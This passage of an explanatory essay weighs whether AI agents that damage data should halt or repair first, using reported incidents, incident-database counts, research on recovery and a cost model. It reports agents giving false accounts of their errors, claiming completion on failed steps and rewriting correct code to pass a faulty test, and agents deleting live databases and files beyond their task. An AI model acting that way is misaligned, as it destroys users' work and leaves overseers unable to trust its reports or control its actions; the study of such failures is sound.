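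The agent then told Lemkin, wrongly, that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes his later post that the rollback had worked. The Stack, a technology news site, points out that Replit's introductory documentation described a rollback that also reversed database changes. That documentation covered the development environment, and Lemkin had lost live data, so it may not have been obvious that a rollback would work. But the agent presented a guess as a fact. A user who believed it might have spent days re-entering data, or built a new database over the one that could still be saved.

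The deletion is well documented. Lemkin posted screenshots, and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed that the agent had deleted production data. He added that the company had backups and could restore a whole project with one click. The sequence of events is less certain because, as The Stack notes, Lemkin didn't publish his exact prompts. The agent said it had panicked, but that explanation is no more reliable than the PocketOS agent's.

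A year later, another agent reportedly told the user about its error without being asked. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), describes a developer who had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to his website's live database. The agent ran a tool that compares database designs. The tool needs a scratch database that it can wipe, and the agent gave it the live one. The tool reset all 22 tables and rebuilt the database from outdated design files. Two tables disappeared entirely because those files had never included them.

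The agent first wrote that it had to stop and check for damage. Then it told the developer that the database was gone, that the agent was at fault and that it had to tell him immediately. Antipov does not mention the agent trying to repair the damage. The developer recovered much of the data from backups and other sources but had to rebuild part of the site.

This is close to what a Toyota worker should do, but the evidence is one Reddit post about a personal project, retold by a Russian security news site. Users also can't count on the model to behave this way, because the agent that wrote "Sorry, typo" ran on the same model.

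The September 2026 case is similar. A developer asked Claude Code to repair some software using copies of his files and to leave the originals alone. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* reports that ten of the eleven repair jobs went well. In the last, the agent cleared out an old test area containing 614 Windows junctions, which look like ordinary folders but lead to other places on the disk. The cleanup followed the junctions into the live files and deleted 48,218 of those files, along with about 7,300 that it was supposed to delete. The agent then told the developer to stop and read its message, because it had broken something.

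By then the agent had almost finished. TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* reports that the live files disappeared in 103 seconds, or about 470 a second. At a steady rate, even a user who stopped the agent after ten seconds would have lost about 4,700 files.

The cleanup had also damaged the project's store of earlier versions, which could still list thousands of file names but not recover their contents. Türkiye Gazetesi's *Yapay zeka ajanı 48 bin dosyayı sildi*, a Turkish newspaper report, adds that Claude Code's built-in undo reverses changes made with its own editing tools but not deletions made through typed system commands. An agent that promised to undo such a deletion would have been wrong, just as Replit's agent was wrong to say that its own deletion could not be undone.

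This account has the weakest sourcing of the three. It comes from a Reddit post that has since disappeared, and TechRadar writes "allegedly" when reporting it. Its numbers are consistent with one another, though.

In the older reports, agents rarely admitted their mistakes promptly. In cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell how the agent reacted, it carried on as if nothing had happened in 68 per cent, apologised in 21 per cent and gave a false account in 11 per cent. Their reports end in March 2026, before Opus 5, and people are more likely to complain in public about an agent that hid its mistake than about one that admitted and fixed it, so the share of agents that stay silent in everyday use could be much lower.

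### How often anyone stops a harmful system

If an agent carries on after an error, somebody else has to stop it. Perez looked for such stops in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms in which AI played a part. Two AI models from rival companies classified each incident separately, and Perez settled their disagreements by a fixed procedure. In 972 of the 1,213 incidents that remained after screening, or about 80 per cent, nothing stopped the system while it was doing harm. In the other 241, a built-in technical cutoff stopped the system only 32 times, and companies, courts, regulators or infrastructure providers stopped it in the rest.

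A withdrawal after the harm is complete doesn't count as a stop, so a deletion that takes nine seconds would normally count as unstopped, however quickly the user reacted afterwards.

Perez classed 120 incidents as agentic, meaning that the system pursued a goal over several steps with little supervision. People or safeguards stopped 32 per cent of these, compared with 18 per cent of incidents involving tools that weren't agentic. In 35 of the unstopped agentic incidents, a stop was possible in principle, but nobody had provided the technical means (30 incidents) or legal means (five). By subtraction, somebody could have stopped the system in about 47 others but didn't.

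The count is weaker evidence about coding agents than it may appear, because only six of the 30 technical gaps involved software agents, while 15 involved vehicles and eight involved robots. The two models also agreed less often on how autonomous a system was than on what had stopped it. The true share of stopped systems is probably higher, since a harm that someone quietly prevented is less likely to reach a public database.

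### The price of waiting until morning

An agent is reorganising a company's customer records overnight when it finds that it has overwritten some of them. The user will be back in 480 minutes and will then need 20 minutes to fix the problem. Each minute of delay costs £1, and stopping itself costs nothing. The agent could instead attempt a repair, which would take one minute, cause £1 of harm in that time and have a 90 per cent chance of success. Attempting the repair would also add an expected £50 in costs from recurrence and lost evidence.

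Under the cost test used for the car door and the website, halting costs £500, while the cost of repairing first depends on what a failed repair would do. The table also shows the same error in a coding session, where the user can answer in a minute.

| Situation | Halt, £ | Repair first, £ |
|---|---|---|
| Overnight, a failed repair adds £10,000 of damage | 500 | 1,101 |
| Overnight, a tested rollback limits the damage to £100 | 500 | 111 |
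| User present, a failed repair adds £10,000 | 21 | 1,053 |
| User present, a tested rollback limits the damage to £100 | 21 | 63 |

When the user is present, the agent should stop and ask, even if it has a good rollback. Overnight, it should repair first only if a failed repair would add less than about £3,990 to the cost. A more capable agent could also justify the risk, but with £10,000 at stake it would need a chance of success above about 96 per cent, compared with 26 per cent with the tested rollback.

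Halting is also cheaper if only part of the work has to stop. If the agent can leave the damaged records alone and continue with the others, the delay may cost 10p a minute instead of £1. Waiting for the user then costs £50, while repairing first costs £66 even with the rollback.

The 90 per cent is probably too high. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) collected 129 errors that agents had made in tests, then had 12 models resume work from the moment after each error. A full recovery required the agent to correct the error, leave other data intact, finish the task and, where there was a simulated user, tell the user about the error. The best model managed this 16 per cent of the time without help and 27 per cent with repair guidance.

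Most of the agents were continuing another model's work, and ten of the 12 models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download them. An agent might do better with its own mistakes. Some runs also corrected the error but failed for another reason. Even so, a 27 per cent chance would only just justify the rollback in the overnight example, since repairing would cost £489. Without the rollback, repairing would cost more than £7,700.

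### The case for repairing first

Many of an agent's errors are trivial. If it saves a report in the wrong folder at midnight, it can move the file in a second, and the user would not want the work to stop until morning. Frequent questions also weaken supervision. Zhong and colleagues describe users who tire of approving every action and start to approve everything without checking, or switch the questions off. If an agent stops for every misplaced file, its user may therefore no longer be checking when it proposes a dangerous command.

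Dokme and colleagues likewise don't require an agent to ask before correcting an error, because the correction restores the user's own data. In one example from their tests, an OpenAI model, GPT-6.1-sol, took 14 steps to fix an error and report it, compared with 18 when it asked first.

An agent that treats its own slip as trivial has to be right about that. The deleted profile folder looked to the agent like a misplaced backup. A sensible limit is to let agents correct small slips by moving or renaming things, but not by deleting anything.

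Better tools can make more errors reversible. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that saves the state of the files as an agent works and holds back the agent's changes until the user accepts them. In 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes looked to the agent like part of the job, but the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before, about 99 per cent of the time, and interrupted the user less.

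Saved states protect files but can't recall an email or a payment. An agent that has restored damaged records doesn't have to resume the task that damaged them. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) separates the choice of a saved state from permission to continue from it. The Google Home team would have benefited from separating these decisions when it raised the quota and resumed the release.

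### The case for halting first

An agent that has made a mistake often doesn't know that it made one, or what the mistake was. For example, a command that enables roaming on the wrong customer's phone line returns the same success message as the right command. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), researchers planted faults in the tools agents were using. Agents treated the failure as a problem in 91.3 per cent of trials when the tool reported an error, but in only 58.8 per cent when it returned a plausible wrong value. The gap remained even when agents were asked to check after every step.

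Knowing about the error may not be enough for an agent to correct it either. In one of the environments that Dokme and colleagues used, telling agents that an error had occurred, or even where, barely changed how often they corrected it. Telling them how to repair it raised the number of runs in which they did so from 10 to 70 out of 228. This matches what Xiao and colleagues found about written remedies, and it suggests that an agent without a written remedy should usually stop.

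Agents can also try to fix work that was already correct. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tests what they do when someone wrongly accuses them of an error. In one task, the agent has correctly sent a monthly payment of €12,000, and the researchers record whether it reverses the payment and sends a replacement to an unverified account. An agent that halts leaves the correct payment in place.

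Training can also reward an agent for looking successful. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) cites research suggesting that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its results, can make it favour whatever it believes graders reward, sometimes at the expense of honesty. Such an agent has a reason to prefer a quick repair that hides its error over a halt that exposes it. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) found that coding agents reported completion and named no shortcoming in 52 per cent of the steps they had failed. One agent changed correct code to match a faulty test it had written.

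Both worries also apply to halting. An agent that doesn't notice its error will neither halt nor repair it, and one that tries to look successful can still write a misleading report after it halts. An agent may also halt when nothing is wrong. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, agents reported a problem in 26.8 per cent of trials where none existed, and each needless halt in the overnight example would cost up to £500.

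An agent can avoid some of those halts by checking the records before it decides whether to stop. Counting them or comparing them with yesterday's copy doesn't alter them, so it is safe under either rule. If the agent is still unsure after checking, and a wrong repair could do serious damage, it should halt. Because the agent's own judgement is in doubt, someone else should decide in advance which repairs are safe, as Google does with its closed list of mitigations.

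### Telling the user at once

Whether an agent halts or repairs, it can first send the user a message, in case it never gets another chance to report. Shortening the user's wait is a weaker reason. In the overnight example the repair takes only a minute, so by the formula for early calls, sending the message first saves just 10p.

*When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) examined 739 trials in which an agent had damaged data. In 172 of them, the agent left no report, claimed that nothing had changed or failed to name anything it had changed. In 122 of those 172 trials, the agent reached its step limit before writing a report. If these agents had reported the damage as soon as they found it, the user would have had an account of it even though the agent never finished.

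An early message also lets a user who is awake prevent a bad repair, and it leaves a record outside the agent's memory. If that record halves the cost of recurrence and lost evidence, it saves £25 in the overnight example. The message costs almost nothing if it waits in an inbox until morning.

Occasionally an agent has to stop ongoing damage before it messages the user. If a script is deleting 470 files a second, another 2,350 files will be gone after the five seconds it takes to write a message. The agent should end the script first, much as a pilot controls the plane before calling the tower. This exception covers only stopping the damage, and the agent should still report before it tries to rebuild anything.

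The message should separate what the agent observed from what it guessed. "I deleted these 22 tables, and I haven't checked whether a backup exists" would have helped Lemkin more than a confident claim that recovery was impossible. The developers whom Choudhuri and colleagues surveyed also wanted AI tools to show when they were uncertain.

Instructions can improve such reports. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) tested six models on 100 tasks in which a tool had already failed. Models that followed a structured policy for reporting evidence made far fewer false claims of success, and their answers remained useful. However, the tests did not cover failures that the models had caused themselves.

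Some errors justify waking the user. If a phone call would bring her to the keyboard in 15 minutes, halting would cost £35 instead of £500. When a failed repair could add £10,000 of damage, the call is therefore worth making unless waking her costs more than the £465 it saves. If the agent has a tested rollback, the alternative to calling costs only £111, so the call is worth at most £76. Many people would rather sleep and read about the error in the morning, so the user should decide before she goes to bed how large a saving would justify waking her.
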